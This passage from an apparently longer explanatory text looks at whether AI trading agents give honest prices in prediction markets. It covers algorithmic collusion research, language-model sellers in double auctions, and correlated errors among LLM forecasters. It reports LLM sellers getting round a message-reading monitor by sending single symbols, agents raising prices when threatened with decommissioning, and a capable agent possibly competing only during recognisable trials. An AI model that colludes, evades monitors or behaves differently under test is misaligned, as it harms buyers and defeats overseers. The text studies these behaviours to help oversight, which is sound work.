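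Khandani and Lo suggest that one large fund had to raise cash quickly, perhaps because of losses in an unrelated market, so it sold the shares it owned and bought back those it had bet against. Other funds had similar models and positions, so these trades moved prices against all of them at once. Some then reduced their own positions to limit their losses, which moved prices further. Khandani and Lo did not identify the first fund, and their account remains a hypothesis, but the rebound on the 10th fits it well. Prices would have had no reason to return if the models had simply been wrong about the companies.

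The same thing could happen in the audit market. With b = 100, suppose five similar agents have together bought Yes from 0.5 up to 0.9, so that each holds about 44 shares. One agent's owner runs short of money and tells it to sell its shares, and the price falls to 0.85. If this triggers a loss limit in a second agent, the price falls to 0.79, below the level at which the company calls in the auditors early, although nothing about the program has changed. Errors that language models share would distort the price even if no one sold, but here the agents could all be right about the program and still cause a false alarm.

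### What trading halts can and cannot do

The CME's safeguard is designed to interrupt cascades of automatic sales. Many traders leave orders to sell if the price falls to a set level, and each sale can trigger the next. In 2010, the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds if a chain of these orders would have moved its price by more than six index points. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the halt. The market then reopened with an auction, like the one at the start of each day, that set one price for all the waiting orders. A halt gives buyers time to arrive and protects sellers from having to trade at the last remaining bidder's price.

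The joint report credits the halt with stopping the fall, and the timing fits. However, Aldrich and colleagues found another possible cause of the recovery. At about the time the crash started, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 began to reach the public record later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the late trades as delayed, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not tell which prices were current, and returned when they could. The researchers call this preliminary, and add that the halt may have been necessary for the labels to catch up. The two events happened too close together to tell from one crash which of them stopped the fall.

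A halt on one exchange can also send the selling elsewhere. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble and Accenture at about 2:46, but orders moved to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Both shares reached their lowest prices more than a minute later, as CME Group pointed out in its account of the day. CME Group had an interest in making this point, because its futures trade in one place and were already rising. But the SEC evidently saw the same weakness, and in June 2010 it approved pauses that stop trading in a share on every US exchange at once.

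A trading halt of this kind would have done little to limit the losses of August 2007. They built up over three days from modest price moves in many shares. Few of these moves would have triggered a halt, and the funds that needed cash would still have needed it when trading resumed.

A five-second pause was enough for the E-mini partly because buyers already had a good idea of its value, having seen it trade several per cent higher a few minutes before and knowing of no news to explain the fall. In a market on the soundness of one program, a pause helps only if it lasts long enough for someone to read the program again, which may take hours. The overseer must also decide in advance what the company does during a halt. If the company acts on the last price before the halt, a developer can push the contract to 0.85, trigger the halt with one more large purchase, and keep the favourable price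 without spending more. Calling in the auditors whenever trading stops would remove that incentive.

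## Trading programs that collude without an agreement

Trading programs pushed prices too far on 6 May 2010, but programs can also learn to move a price too little. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated markets in which several programs had accurate information about an asset's value and learned by trial and error how much to trade. The programs could not send messages and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to trade less on their information than competing traders would. They earned more by doing so, and the price reflected less of that information. Prices in a market of AI agents could therefore mislead an overseer even if every agent has accurate information and none is trying to manipulate the price.

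### Kyle's model with one informed trader and with several

The simulations build on Kyle's model, in which the market maker sees only the total of the informed trader's order and the noise traders' orders. As before, s is the standard deviation of the asset's value and σ that of the noise orders. Suppose the asset is worth m dollars on average and v in fact. The informed trader orders x shares, where a negative number means a sale, and the noise traders order u, which averages zero. The price is then

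p = m + λ(x + u)

where λ is the price impact of one share. The informed trader expects to earn

x · (v − m − λx)

which is largest when x = (v − m)/(2λ). A bigger order would worsen the price of every share in it by more than the extra shares were worth. With this order, the price moves halfway from m to v on average. Because the market maker sets the price at the asset's expected value given the total, λ equals s/(2σ). Doubling the noise therefore halves the price impact, and the price still moves halfway.

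When n informed traders all know v and compete, each orders (v − m)/((n + 1)λ), and the price moves n/(n + 1) of the way to v. If they form a cartel and choose the total order that maximizes their joint profit, the price moves only halfway, however many there are. Suppose the audit contract is worth 50 cents on average, and the agents discover a fault that makes it worth 20. The price falls on average to 30 cents with two competing agents and to 23 with nine, but only to 35 with a cartel.

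Dou and colleagues changed Kyle's model in three ways:

- Between two and nine informed traders meet again and again. They trade a new asset in each period, and everyone learns its value at the end of the period.
- Information-insensitive investors also trade. They ignore news about the asset, buy when its price is below the average value and sell when it is above. Examples are pension funds that hold contracts as a hedge, and small investors who follow price patterns.
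- The market maker dislikes holding a large stock of the asset, as well as setting a wrong price.

If there are many information-insensitive investors, the market maker can easily sell them what it buys. The price then depends mainly on the size of the orders and little on what they might reveal. In the main simulations, each extra share moves the price by about 0.002 dollars. The table applies this figure to two informed traders when the asset is worth one dollar more than average, and ignores noise.

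| What the two traders do | Orders, in shares | Rise in price | Profits, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 and 167 | 0.67 | 55.6 and 55.6 |
| Both keep to the cartel's order | 125 and 125 | 0.50 | 62.5 and 62.5 |
| One keeps to it, the other does not | 125 and 188 | 0.63 | 46.9 and 70.3 |

Both traders earn more if both hold back, but each gains by trading harder while the other holds back. In a single period, they would compete. If they meet repeatedly, a trader that stops holding back may lose more than it gained once the other responds.

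The researchers measured collusion as

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

so Δ is 0 under competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. In the two-trader market the cartel's profit is only 12.5 per cent above the competitive one, so even a high Δ means a modest gain in money.

### How the programs learn

Each program uses Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of scores. The table has a row for every situation the program can encounter and a column for every order it can place. In each period, the program goes through these steps:

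1. It identifies its situation from three numbers: the last period's price, the last asset's value, and the current asset's value. With 31 price levels and 10 values, there are 3,100 possible situations.
2. It chooses one of 15 order sizes. Usually it takes the one with the highest score, but sometimes it picks at random. At first every choice is random, and the share of random choices gradually falls to zero.
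3. The market maker sets the price, and the program receives its profit.
4. It updates the score of the order it has just placed, by the rule below.

new score = (1 − α) · old score + α · (profit + γ · best score in the next situation)

The forgetting rate α (0.01 in the main runs) sets how quickly new results replace old ones. The discount factor γ (here 0.95) is the weight the program gives to the next period. The program has no information about how many rivals it has, how they trade or how the price forms.

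Dou and colleagues ran each market 1,000 times, usually with two programs. A run ended only when neither program's preferred orders had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. They mainly compared a quiet market, where noise orders have a standard deviation of 0.1 shares, with a noisy one, where the standard deviation is 100 shares.

### Punishing a rival who trades too hard

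In the quiet market, Δ averaged about 0.75, and the programs earned about 10 per cent more than competing traders would. To find out why, the researchers made one program trade more aggressively than it had learned to for a single period. It earned more in that period, at the other's expense. In the next period both programs traded aggressively, the price moved sharply, and both earned less than usual. A weaker round followed, and then both returned to small orders.

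The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described this pattern in 1984 as a way for firms to collude when they cannot see one another's actions. Each firm watches the market price and competes hard for a while if the price suggests that another firm has stopped colluding. The programs behaved similarly. They ignored very small price movements and responded about equally strongly to all larger ones. A large random order from the noise traders could trigger the same punishment.

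The programs learn this pattern without reasoning about rivals. While all of them order at random, large orders earn the most, so the programs come to prefer them. Once every program places large orders, profits fall, and so do the scores for large orders. After a modest price movement, the score for a large order eventually drops below the score for a small one, because a large order leads to a period of strong competition. The programs then switch to small orders, which keep price movements modest, so the same situation recurs. After a large price movement, rivals also place large orders, and a large order is still the best reply. These large orders act as the punishment.

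The strongest evidence for this account comes from a test by Dou and colleagues. When they removed the last period's price from the information the programs could use, Δ fell to zero. Longer records of prices, values and orders instead raised profits. Agents with better memories than these simple programs may therefore collude this way more easily.

Traders can punish a rival only if the price reveals what the rival did. Dou and colleagues proved that rational traders cannot sustain collusion by punishment in two cases. The first is when heavy noise trading hides rivals' orders. The second is when information-insensitive investors are scarce, even if there is little noise, because the market is then close to Kyle's original one. In Kyle's model, a single informed trader avoids revealing too much by choosing orders with the same standard deviation as the noise, so the price always reflects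 about as much noise as information.

### Learning the same excessive caution

The programs still earned more than competing traders in both of those cases. When the researchers made one program trade more aggressively in a noisy market, the other did not react, and the first returned to its small orders. The programs kept their orders small because both had wrongly learned that large orders earn little, not because either was deterring the other.

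This happens because bad luck distorts a program's learning for longer than good luck does. Suppose a program places a large buy order and the noise traders buy heavily in the same period. The price jumps, the program loses money, and the score for that order drops. The program then avoids the order, so it rarely discovers that the loss was bad luck. If the noise traders sell instead, the score rises too high, but the program keeps placing the order and the error averages out. The effect is strongest for large orders because noise causes bigger swings in their profits.

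In the noisy market of the earlier two-trader example, random orders typically change the profit on 167 shares by about 33 dollars. With α at 0.01, a score reflects roughly the last 200 trials, which leaves a random error of about 2.4 dollars. Against a competing rival, the competitive order earns only 3.5 dollars more than the cartel's order and only a few cents more than the order sizes next to it, so the program can hardly tell these orders apart. In the quiet market, the random error is about a quarter of a cent.

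Δ is therefore high when noise is very low or very high, and lowest in between. Dou and colleagues call the collusion at low noise "artificial intelligence" and the collusion at high noise "artificial stupidity". In the low-noise market, Δ rose as the programs gave more weight to the future, since a threat of punishment affects only a trader that gives weight to later periods. This weight made almost no difference in the high-noise market.

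### More traders, different traders and the price

Prices moved closer to the assets' true values in both the quiet and noisy markets as more programs joined. In the quiet market, where the number of programs rose from two to nine, Δ fell from four programs onwards. The effect on collusion in the noisy market is unclear, because the theory predicts that Δ falls as traders join, while Dou and colleagues describe it as rising in their simulations.

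Differences between the programs did not reliably prevent collusion. The researchers gave the two programs forgetting rates that differed by up to a factor of 100. In the quiet market, Δ stayed between 0.3 and 0.8 for every combination. In the noisy market, a program with a rate of 0.001 learned more accurately and profited at the expense of a rival with a rate of 0.1. Its Δ reached 1.2, meaning it earned more than a cartel member would, while the rival's was 0.1. When both had the low rate, each had a Δ of only about 0.2, because both had learned that larger orders are profitable.

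An owner whose rivals use crude programs therefore has a reason to buy a better one, and if everyone did so, most of the excessive caution would disappear. Dou and colleagues doubt that this would happen. When they let the programs set their own forgetting rates in a further experiment, the programs tended to end up with high ones, which kept both programs' profits up. Independent owners might not be patient enough to keep the high rates. Better learning would also reduce the caution less in a quiet market, where two programs with the low rate still had a Δ of about 0.4.

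Programs from the same supplier may collude more easily because similar software tends to learn similar behavior. A shared AI model can also produce high prices because its users' prices move together, even if the users have not learned to respond to one another. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) points out this separate danger, and Cao and Hu demonstrated it the same year. Aldridge adds that a market design that works well when traders make random errors may fail when they make similar ones.

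Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness by dividing the variance of the informed orders by the variance of the noise orders. In the two-trader example, competing traders order 333 shares between them and a cartel orders 250, so full collusion reduces this measure by 44 per cent. The reduction is larger with more traders, because competition among them would have made the price more accurate. Nine competing traders would order 450 shares between them, so full collusion reduces the measure by 69 per cent.

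A price that consistently moves too little can still be useful. In the quiet market, nearly all of its movement comes from informed orders, so an overseer who knew that it moved only half as far as it should could estimate the contract's value by doubling the movement. A fall from 50 to 35 cents would indicate a contract worth 20 cents. But this estimate would be wrong during a round of punishment, when the price moves further for the same news, and in a noisy market the doubling would also double the noise. The overseer would also need to know that the agents were colluding, and to what extent.

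### Objections to the word and to the experiment

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the Wharton paper's language, counting 322 variants of the word "collusion" in 44 pages. He argued that colluding means having a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, yet the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Traders collude if they earn more than they would under competition and each could make a short-term gain at the others' expense by deviating. This is close to what economists mean by tacit collusion, and it fits the quiet market, where the programs punish one another. Brown's objection is stronger for the noisy market, where two programs that have separately learned to avoid large orders are making the same mistake, which it is strange to call collusion.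 The distinction matters in practice because hiding past prices from the programs would end the punishment but would not correct the mistake.

Dou and colleagues point out that US antitrust enforcers look for communication or evidence of shared intent, so they would probably not catch either kind of collusion. The overseer of a private market can change the rules or remove an agent because the price is uninformative, without having to prove intent.

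Hao Yang of the Swiss Finance Institute raised more practical doubts in workshop slides about the paper, which share its title, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Yang asked whether anyone trains a trading program for so long before using it, whether there is enough data to do so, and whether conditions would stay the same in the meantime. At one period per second, day and night, 20 million periods take about 231 days, and 50 billion take almost 1,600 years. Yang also asked whether behaviour that matches the theory shows that the programs have learned the principles of collusion.

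The price is the same whether or not the programs understand what they are doing. The length of the training is a serious objection. Audit contracts that pay out after a month could never provide the millions of rounds it requires, so agents would have to learn to collude in a simulation that resembled the real market, or already know how. Language models may already know how, because their training text covers cartels and repeated games.

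### Shops, market makers and petrol stations

Most research on algorithmic collusion concerns sellers that set prices. In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had Q-learning programs sell competing products in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish any seller that undercut the others. Sellers could see every price, and demand never changed, so they could easily tell who had undercut them. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) lists two later results that relax these conditions. Klein found collusion between programs that take turns to set prices, and Calvano and colleagues found it in 2021 among sellers who could not observe random changes in demand. The quiet market of Dou and colleagues relaxes the conditions further, because the traders see only one price, which everyone's orders affect.

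Market makers can also learn not to compete. Colliard, Foucault and Lovo simulated Q-learning programs that quote prices to other traders, some of whom may be better informed. Yang says these programs do not undercut one another and sees this as another case of Q-learning tending toward safe choices. For an overseer, this lack of competition would make false prices last longer. If two market-making agents quote the audit contract at 40 cents to sellers and 60 cents to buyers, an agent that knows the contract is worth 45 cents cannot profit by buying or selling, so the price stays where it is.

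Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations that had begun to use pricing algorithms, and Dou and colleagues cite the results as evidence that such algorithms can lead to collusion and higher prices. The stations were real firms, so the results partly counter the objection that collusion happens only in simulations. They are less direct evidence about trading, because petrol stations post their prices where any rival can read them and face the same few neighbours for years, whereas orders on an exchange are usually anonymous.

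No comparable evidence exists for AI traders. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, found no study that recorded coordination between agents of different firms in a live market. Such coordination would be hard to establish because in a real market, unlike in a simulation, nobody knows the asset's value or can calculate what traders would have done if they were competing.

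### Language models in an auction

Language models can cooperate without long training. Ren and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4 agents quickly raised prices above the competitive level, and others in which language models divided markets among themselves. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested language-model sellers in a market more like an exchange, where the buyers were also language models.

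Five sellers and five buyers traded an unnamed metal for 30 rounds, and each could offer to trade one lot per round. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest offers, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices. Most sellers were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and some were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both more than a year old by late 2026. In the standard version, sellers could send one another a message each round, and their instructions did not suggest using it to fix prices.

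The first two rows of the table compare sellers with and without messages, the next three compare models, and the last three put outside pressure on sellers who can send messages. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Sellers | Average trade price | Range | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, messages allowed | 90.52 | 88.06–92.87 | 451 |
| GPT-4.1, no messages | 87.71 | 86.18–89.69 | 613 |
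| Five GPT-4.1, buyers of both models | 91.44 | 89.57–93.22 | 603 |
| Five Claude, buyers of both models | 88.63 | 86.33–90.97 | 536 |
| Three GPT-4.1 and two Claude, buyers of both models | 89.37 | 87.82–90.97 | 638 |
| Overseer reads the messages | 86.24 | 85.15–87.30 | 365 |
| Chief executive demands high margins | 96.26 | 95.84–96.60 | 378 |
| Both overseer and chief executive | 96.16 | 95.65–96.55 | 450 |

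Messages raised the average price by almost three dollars, and the sellers' asking prices grew more alike over the rounds. But the price ranges with and without messages overlap, and there were only ten sessions of each kind. Sellers who could exchange messages also made less money in total, so they were not a successful cartel. The prices and profits together imply that they sold roughly half as many lots, because they held out for prices that buyers often refused.

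Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between the sellers' cost of $80 and the buyers' value of $100, as the competitive price. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, all of them could gain from trading at any price between cost and value, so a price of $91 is not by itself evidence of collusion. Comparisons between the versions are more informative. The differences between models are too small for firm conclusions, although the Claude sellers seemed more willing to compromise.

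The overseer was another language model, which read all the messages and scored them for collusion from 1 to 4. Sellers knew they could lose their licences. After a score of 4, they could send at most five characters at a time. Some then sent a single symbol, such as a downward arrow, apparently to suggest lower prices. Prices were about four dollars lower than in the standard version, and here the ranges do not overlap.

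The chief executive's message had the largest effect. It told the sellers that management tracked the average price of their sales, and that they would be "decommissioned" if their margins were poor. Prices rose to about $96, and the overseer then made almost no difference. The higher prices may not be a result of collusion, because a seller judged on its average price has a good reason to refuse low-priced sales whatever the other sellers do. The number of sales fell sharply, which is consistent with this explanation. An overseer of AI agents should therefore find out what instructions their owners have given them, since five agents with the same bad instruction could maintain a high price without trying to cooperate.

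The researchers also had a language model grade each seller's private reasoning for signs of coordination, but an agent's stated reasoning alone is not reliable evidence of whether it is colluding.

### Testing agents by their prices

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes requiring AI agents to pass a behavioural test before they make decisions in real markets. Its experiments used a pricing game like that of Calvano and colleagues, between two sellers with costs of $1.00 per unit. The competitive price was $1.473, and a cartel would charge $1.925. Each seller was a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and each game lasted 300 rounds.

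When told only to maximise profit, the sellers charged $1.669 on average and Δ was 0.44, although they had started near the competitive price. A warning that their behaviour would be monitored reduced Δ to 0.28. Fines imposed by another copy of the model barely helped. When the instructions told the sellers to avoid collusion, Δ fell to 0.19 but the average price rose to $1.90. Δ fell because the sellers' prices were so high and erratic that they lost sales, not because they had started to compete.

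That result suggests that some of the apparent collusion is poor judgement by a small model. When the researchers described the same game in abstract symbols, the sellers charged $2.83, far above the price even a cartel would choose. Instructions against collusion also worked better with GPT-5.4, a larger model. The paper's claim that reasoning models are predisposed to collude therefore goes further than these experiments support, but the case for testing models before use still holds, because a model that overcharges through incompetence also harms buyers.

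Critics often object that real markets are messier than such experiments, with more firms and changing conditions. The paper replies that real markets also have features that make collusion easier, such as stable sets of competitors and predictable demand. The results of Dou and colleagues partly support both sides, because noise prevented the programs from punishing one another but then led them to become too cautious. Another objection is that the law generally lets people follow a rival's prices without an agreement, so banning machines from doing so would be a double standard. The paper argues that the law tolerates this because people find it hard to sustain, and that AI agents may not.

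To pass the proposed test, agents would have to keep prices near the competitive level and earn low profits, so the sellers that charged $1.90 would fail. Agents would face copies of themselves, known colluders and known competitors in scenarios that had never appeared on the internet. A certificate would apply only to a fixed set of instructions, and later changes to the model or its prompt would void it.

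Regulators already screen prices for signs of cartels. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how electricity regulators look for unusually close bids, and how machine learning can identify rigged tenders from bidding patterns. Close agreement is a poor warning sign of collusion in a prediction market, because honest agents with the same evidence should also agree.

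A better screen would compare prices with outcomes. If agents regularly stop at 35 cents when a contract is worth 20, about 20 of every 100 contracts priced at 35 cents will pay out, instead of the roughly 35 expected if the price were accurate. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. However, the screen cannot distinguish collusion from ordinary competition between two agents, who also stop short of the contract's value, at 30 cents in the earlier example. It would also miss collusion in Kyle's original market, where the market maker allows for the informed traders' restraint, so prices are right on average but move less than they would if the traders competed.

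Idowu and colleagues also review ways to prevent collusion. Some of them suit a market in information better than others:

- **Penalties.** In simulations by Chica and colleagues, a penalty on sellers that charged more than the market average almost eliminated collusion between Q-learning programs. A similar penalty for agents that disagree with the average price would silence the one agent that had found a fault.
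- **Rewards for informers.** Cartel members often confess in return for immunity. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion in this way. Idowu and colleagues expect the method to work especially well against tacit collusion, but a program that has merely learned caution has nothing to confess.
- **Sealed bids.** If traders cannot see one another's offers, they cannot quickly punish a rival that breaks ranks. The drawback is that an agent that cannot see the price cannot correct it either.
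- **New entrants.** Three French mobile phone companies had avoided offering cheap brands until a fourth company, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012. An overseer could add an agent built on a different model, preferably one that has never traded with the others.

Sanctioning a particular agent may achieve little, because its owner can retrain it slightly and enter it under a new name. Responsibility is also hard to assign when several agents have gradually learned the same behavior.

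The choice of market may matter more than any of these measures. Under the LMSR, a group of traders, like a single trader, expects to earn the most by moving the price to the right level. Suppose a program has a 10 per cent chance of passing its audit, and b is 100. Agents that bring the price from 0.5 down to 0.1 expect to earn 36.8 dollars together, but only 25.2 dollars if they stop at 0.3. A group that holds back gives up profit to the sponsor, whereas in an order book or in Kyle's market it gains at other traders' expense.

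However, agents can still learn to be too cautious under the LMSR. An agent that correctly moves the price from 0.5 to 0.1 still loses 160.9 dollars in the one case in ten where the program passes. If that happens early, an agent that learns from its own results may avoid large bets from then on, even though they are profitable on average. Rewarding agents on their average result across many contracts would reduce the effect of one unlucky loss.

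An overseer could test for both problems in trial markets. It could plant known faults in some programs, calculate how far the price should fall, and measure how far the agents move it. It could also place a large order and watch for a burst of aggressive trading in the next round, as Dou and colleagues did. But a capable agent may recognise a trial and compete only there, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits only during tests. The overseer should therefore plant the faults in programs that the company would have audited anyway, among contracts that look the same as all the others.

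## Prediction markets whose traders are language models

The trading programs of Dou and colleagues left prices wrong either because holding back was profitable or because earlier large orders had gone badly. Language models can leave a price wrong even when each one trades fully on its own forecast, because their forecasts tend to share the same errors. Begin and colleagues measured this tendency in markets where all the traders had the same information. Galanis gave each trader different partial information about the answer and tested whether trading could combine it.

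### Ten copies of one model

Begin and colleagues used copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, as trading agents. The agents bet on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with one right and one wrong answer to each question. Ten agents traded on each question in random order for three rounds. Each agent saw the current prices, named the answer it thought was right and stated its confidence. If its confidence c was above the price p of that answer, a fixed rule set its bet at a fraction c − p of its money, up to 95 per cent. Each agent began with $100 and carried its gains and losses through 50 questions.

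Under this rule, an agent that is 95 per cent sure and sees a price of 0.50 spends $45, which raises the price to about 0.68. A second agent with the same confidence then spends $27 and raises it to about 0.76. The price keeps climbing as long as the copies agree, even though the later ones add no new information.

The researchers marked each agent's answers as right or wrong and calculated how strongly the marks of each pair of agents were correlated. This error correlation, ρ, is 1 if two agents are always wrong on the same questions, and 0 if one agent's mistakes give no clue to the other's. The effective number of forecasters is how many independent forecasters a group of N is worth:

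effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula for the effective number of forecasters comes from survey sampling. If each forecast has an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of N forecasts has an error variance of σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasts would give the same variance, so this is the effective number. For the ten copies, ρ was 0.70, so the effective number is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4. Adding copies hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.43.

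As in the earlier example, suppose ten agents each have a 30 per cent chance of overlooking a fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is close to zero. If their errors are correlated, with ρ at 0.70, that chance is about 14 per cent under a standard statistical model.

Market accuracy stayed flat as the number of copies grew:

| Agents | Accuracy | Measured effective number |
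|---|---|---|
| 1, without a market | 70.2% ± 1.7 | 1 |
| 5 | 67.6% ± 4.0 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% ± 2.8 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% ± 5.8 | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% ± 1.5 | 1.48 |

Begin and colleagues emphasize a different run, in which ten agents scored 67.6 per cent, and conclude that the market does worse than one agent working alone, which scored 70.2 per cent. But that run has a margin of error of 5.2 points, and another market of ten honest agents scored 70.4 per cent. The evidence therefore shows only that the extra copies brought no measurable gain, not that the market is worse than a single agent.

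This is to be expected from copies with the same information, since they differ mainly through the randomness in how a language model picks its words. Suppose the model answers one question correctly in 90 per cent of attempts and another in 20 per cent. Adding copies makes the market more likely to be right about the first question and more likely to be wrong about the second.

The figure of 0.70 needs some caution, because any group of traders, including people, will make correlated errors if some questions are harder than others. Begin and colleagues did not measure ρ for people on the same questions. Misconceptions common in the training text probably raise ρ further. Still, there is separate evidence that language models are unusually alike. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that in coordination games, the models' choices were much more uniform than people's when nothing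 rewarded agreement, and that the models were fairly poor at staying different when differences were valuable.

### How preference training affects the errors

After a chat model has learned to predict text, it is usually trained further. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns to favour the kind of answer that raters chose when comparing two. Begin and colleagues compared models just before and just after direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training.

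| Model | ρ before | ρ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 variant from Princeton, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton pair shows the largest increase in correlation but is the weakest evidence, because the model barely beat chance before preference training, and random guesses are uncorrelated. The two Tulu pairs are more convincing. In the larger pair, ten copies of the model were equivalent to 1.9 independent forecasters before preference training and 1.3 after it.

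Begin and colleagues conclude that markets of language models become more uniform as the models become better aligned. But the alignment training also raised the larger model's accuracy by ten points, so an overseer should probably still choose the more accurate model and pay for fewer copies of it.

A low error correlation (ρ) is also a poor goal in itself, because random mistakes reduce it. A language model's temperature setting controls how random its output is. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, ρ fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy fell by about two points. At 1.5, ρ was only 0.21, which in theory makes ten copies equivalent to 3.4 independent forecasters, but accuracy had dropped to 61.9 per cent.

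### Mixing models and roles

Different models make more varied mistakes than copies of one model do. Across four families of small models, the average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. At a correlation of 0.40, ten agents that each run a different model are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. If five agents run one model and five run another, 20 of the 45 pairs are still copies, and the same correlations give an effective number of about 1.7.

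Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, is cheaper. It reduced ρ from 0.60 to 0.44, which raised the effective number from 1.6 to 2.1. Accuracy was 73.2 per cent with roles and 70.4 per cent without, a difference well within the margin of error.

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, found that larger models were less independent. GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, which come from three different companies, tried to work out how 1,189 Kalshi questions had resolved. Their errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69, so the three models were equivalent to only 1.3 to 1.5 independent forecasters. A vote weighted by confidence was right 83.4 per cent of the time, one percentage point better than the best model alone. All three read the same search results, which probably raised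 the correlations because one misleading article could affect them all.

When all three models agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47 per cent of the questions, they were still right 97.9 per cent of the time. Kota proposes settling such questions automatically and sending the rest to people. Similarly, an overseer could call in the auditors whenever different models disagree about the audit contract, whatever its price.

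A weaker model can be worth adding if its errors differ from those of the other models. For any set of forecasts, the squared error of their average equals the average of their squared errors minus their average squared distance from that average. Suppose two agents put the chance of passing the audit at 0.9 and 0.5, and the program fails. Their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53. Their average forecast, 0.7, has a squared error of 0.49. The difference of 0.04 is the squared distance of each forecast from 0.7. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the strongest general models made tightly correlated forecasts. xAI's Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy, but it was the hardest member of the best combination to replace because it was the least like the others.

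*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) points out that different forecasts do not always mean different errors. Three agents that put a faulty program's chance of passing at 0.80, 0.90 and 0.99 disagree, but all are too optimistic. If they make this kind of mistake on the same programs, averaging their forecasts will not correct it.

### Dishonest traders in a market and in a debate

Begin and colleagues also replaced some of the ten Llama agents with dishonest ones, which they told to identify the right answer and bet against it. They compared the market with a debate in which the agents gave their answers and reasons, read one another's, and answered again.

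| Honest and dishonest agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

The market did better than the debate when many agents were dishonest, but worse when few were. One likely reason is that agents carried their losses over from one question to the next. An agent that keeps betting against right answers runs out of money, but a dishonest agent in the debate could argue as much as before. Even so, the market was only about ten points better than a coin toss when most traders were dishonest, which is too little for an overseer to rely on. The first row is uncertain because the paper gives the same market figure and margin of error for ten honest agents.

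Studies disagree on whether debate among honest models improves their forecasts. When Kota's three models debated the Kalshi questions, their accuracy fell to about 76 per cent, below that of each model alone, because models that were confidently wrong persuaded others that had been right. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a study in which discussion improved the forecasts of groups of different models but not those of groups of copies of the same model.

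In a further test, the dishonest agents skipped their bet whenever the price of the right answer was above 0.65. With eight dishonest agents out of ten, market accuracy rose from 55.2 to 77.2 per cent. Begin and colleagues see this as deterrence, since overturning a confident price under the LMSR takes a lot of money. But deterrence alone cannot explain why this market was more accurate than a market of honest agents, which was right about 68 per cent of the time.

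Shared mistakes are a better explanation. When the honest agents are wrong, their dishonest copies usually believe the same wrong answer, so they buy the right one when they bet against it. The rule cancelled the dishonest bets mainly on questions where the honest agents were right, and kept them where the honest agents were wrong. It could do so because the researchers' software had the right answers, and a real manipulator would have no reason to follow such a rule. Begin and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit, because their agents nearly always reported 90 to 100 per cent confidence, however accurate they were.

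### Three traders with different information

The survey also reports that agents avoid herding if each receives different evidence. An overseer could apply this by giving each agent a different part of the program to read. The price would then have to combine the agents' findings. Under the betting rule of Begin and colleagues, traders did not try to infer what other traders knew.

Galanis tested this kind of inference. Three agents took turns trading in an LMSR market on whether a company's profits would exceed a million. The answer depended on three facts, such as whether sales in a certain country would be high enough, and each fact was equally likely to be Yes or No. Each agent knew one fact at the first three levels of difficulty and two at the fourth. The agents also knew which facts the others had been given, and together they always had enough information to settle the question.

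The table shows the prices that perfect reasoners would set, one after another, if each cared only about its current trade. The last column gives the median final price of the correct answer (Yes or No) across 1,772 markets in January 2026.

| Level | The Yes contract pays if | The three facts | Ideal prices of Yes | Median price of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | at least two facts are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | nearly 1 |
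| Medium | all three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | nearly 1 |
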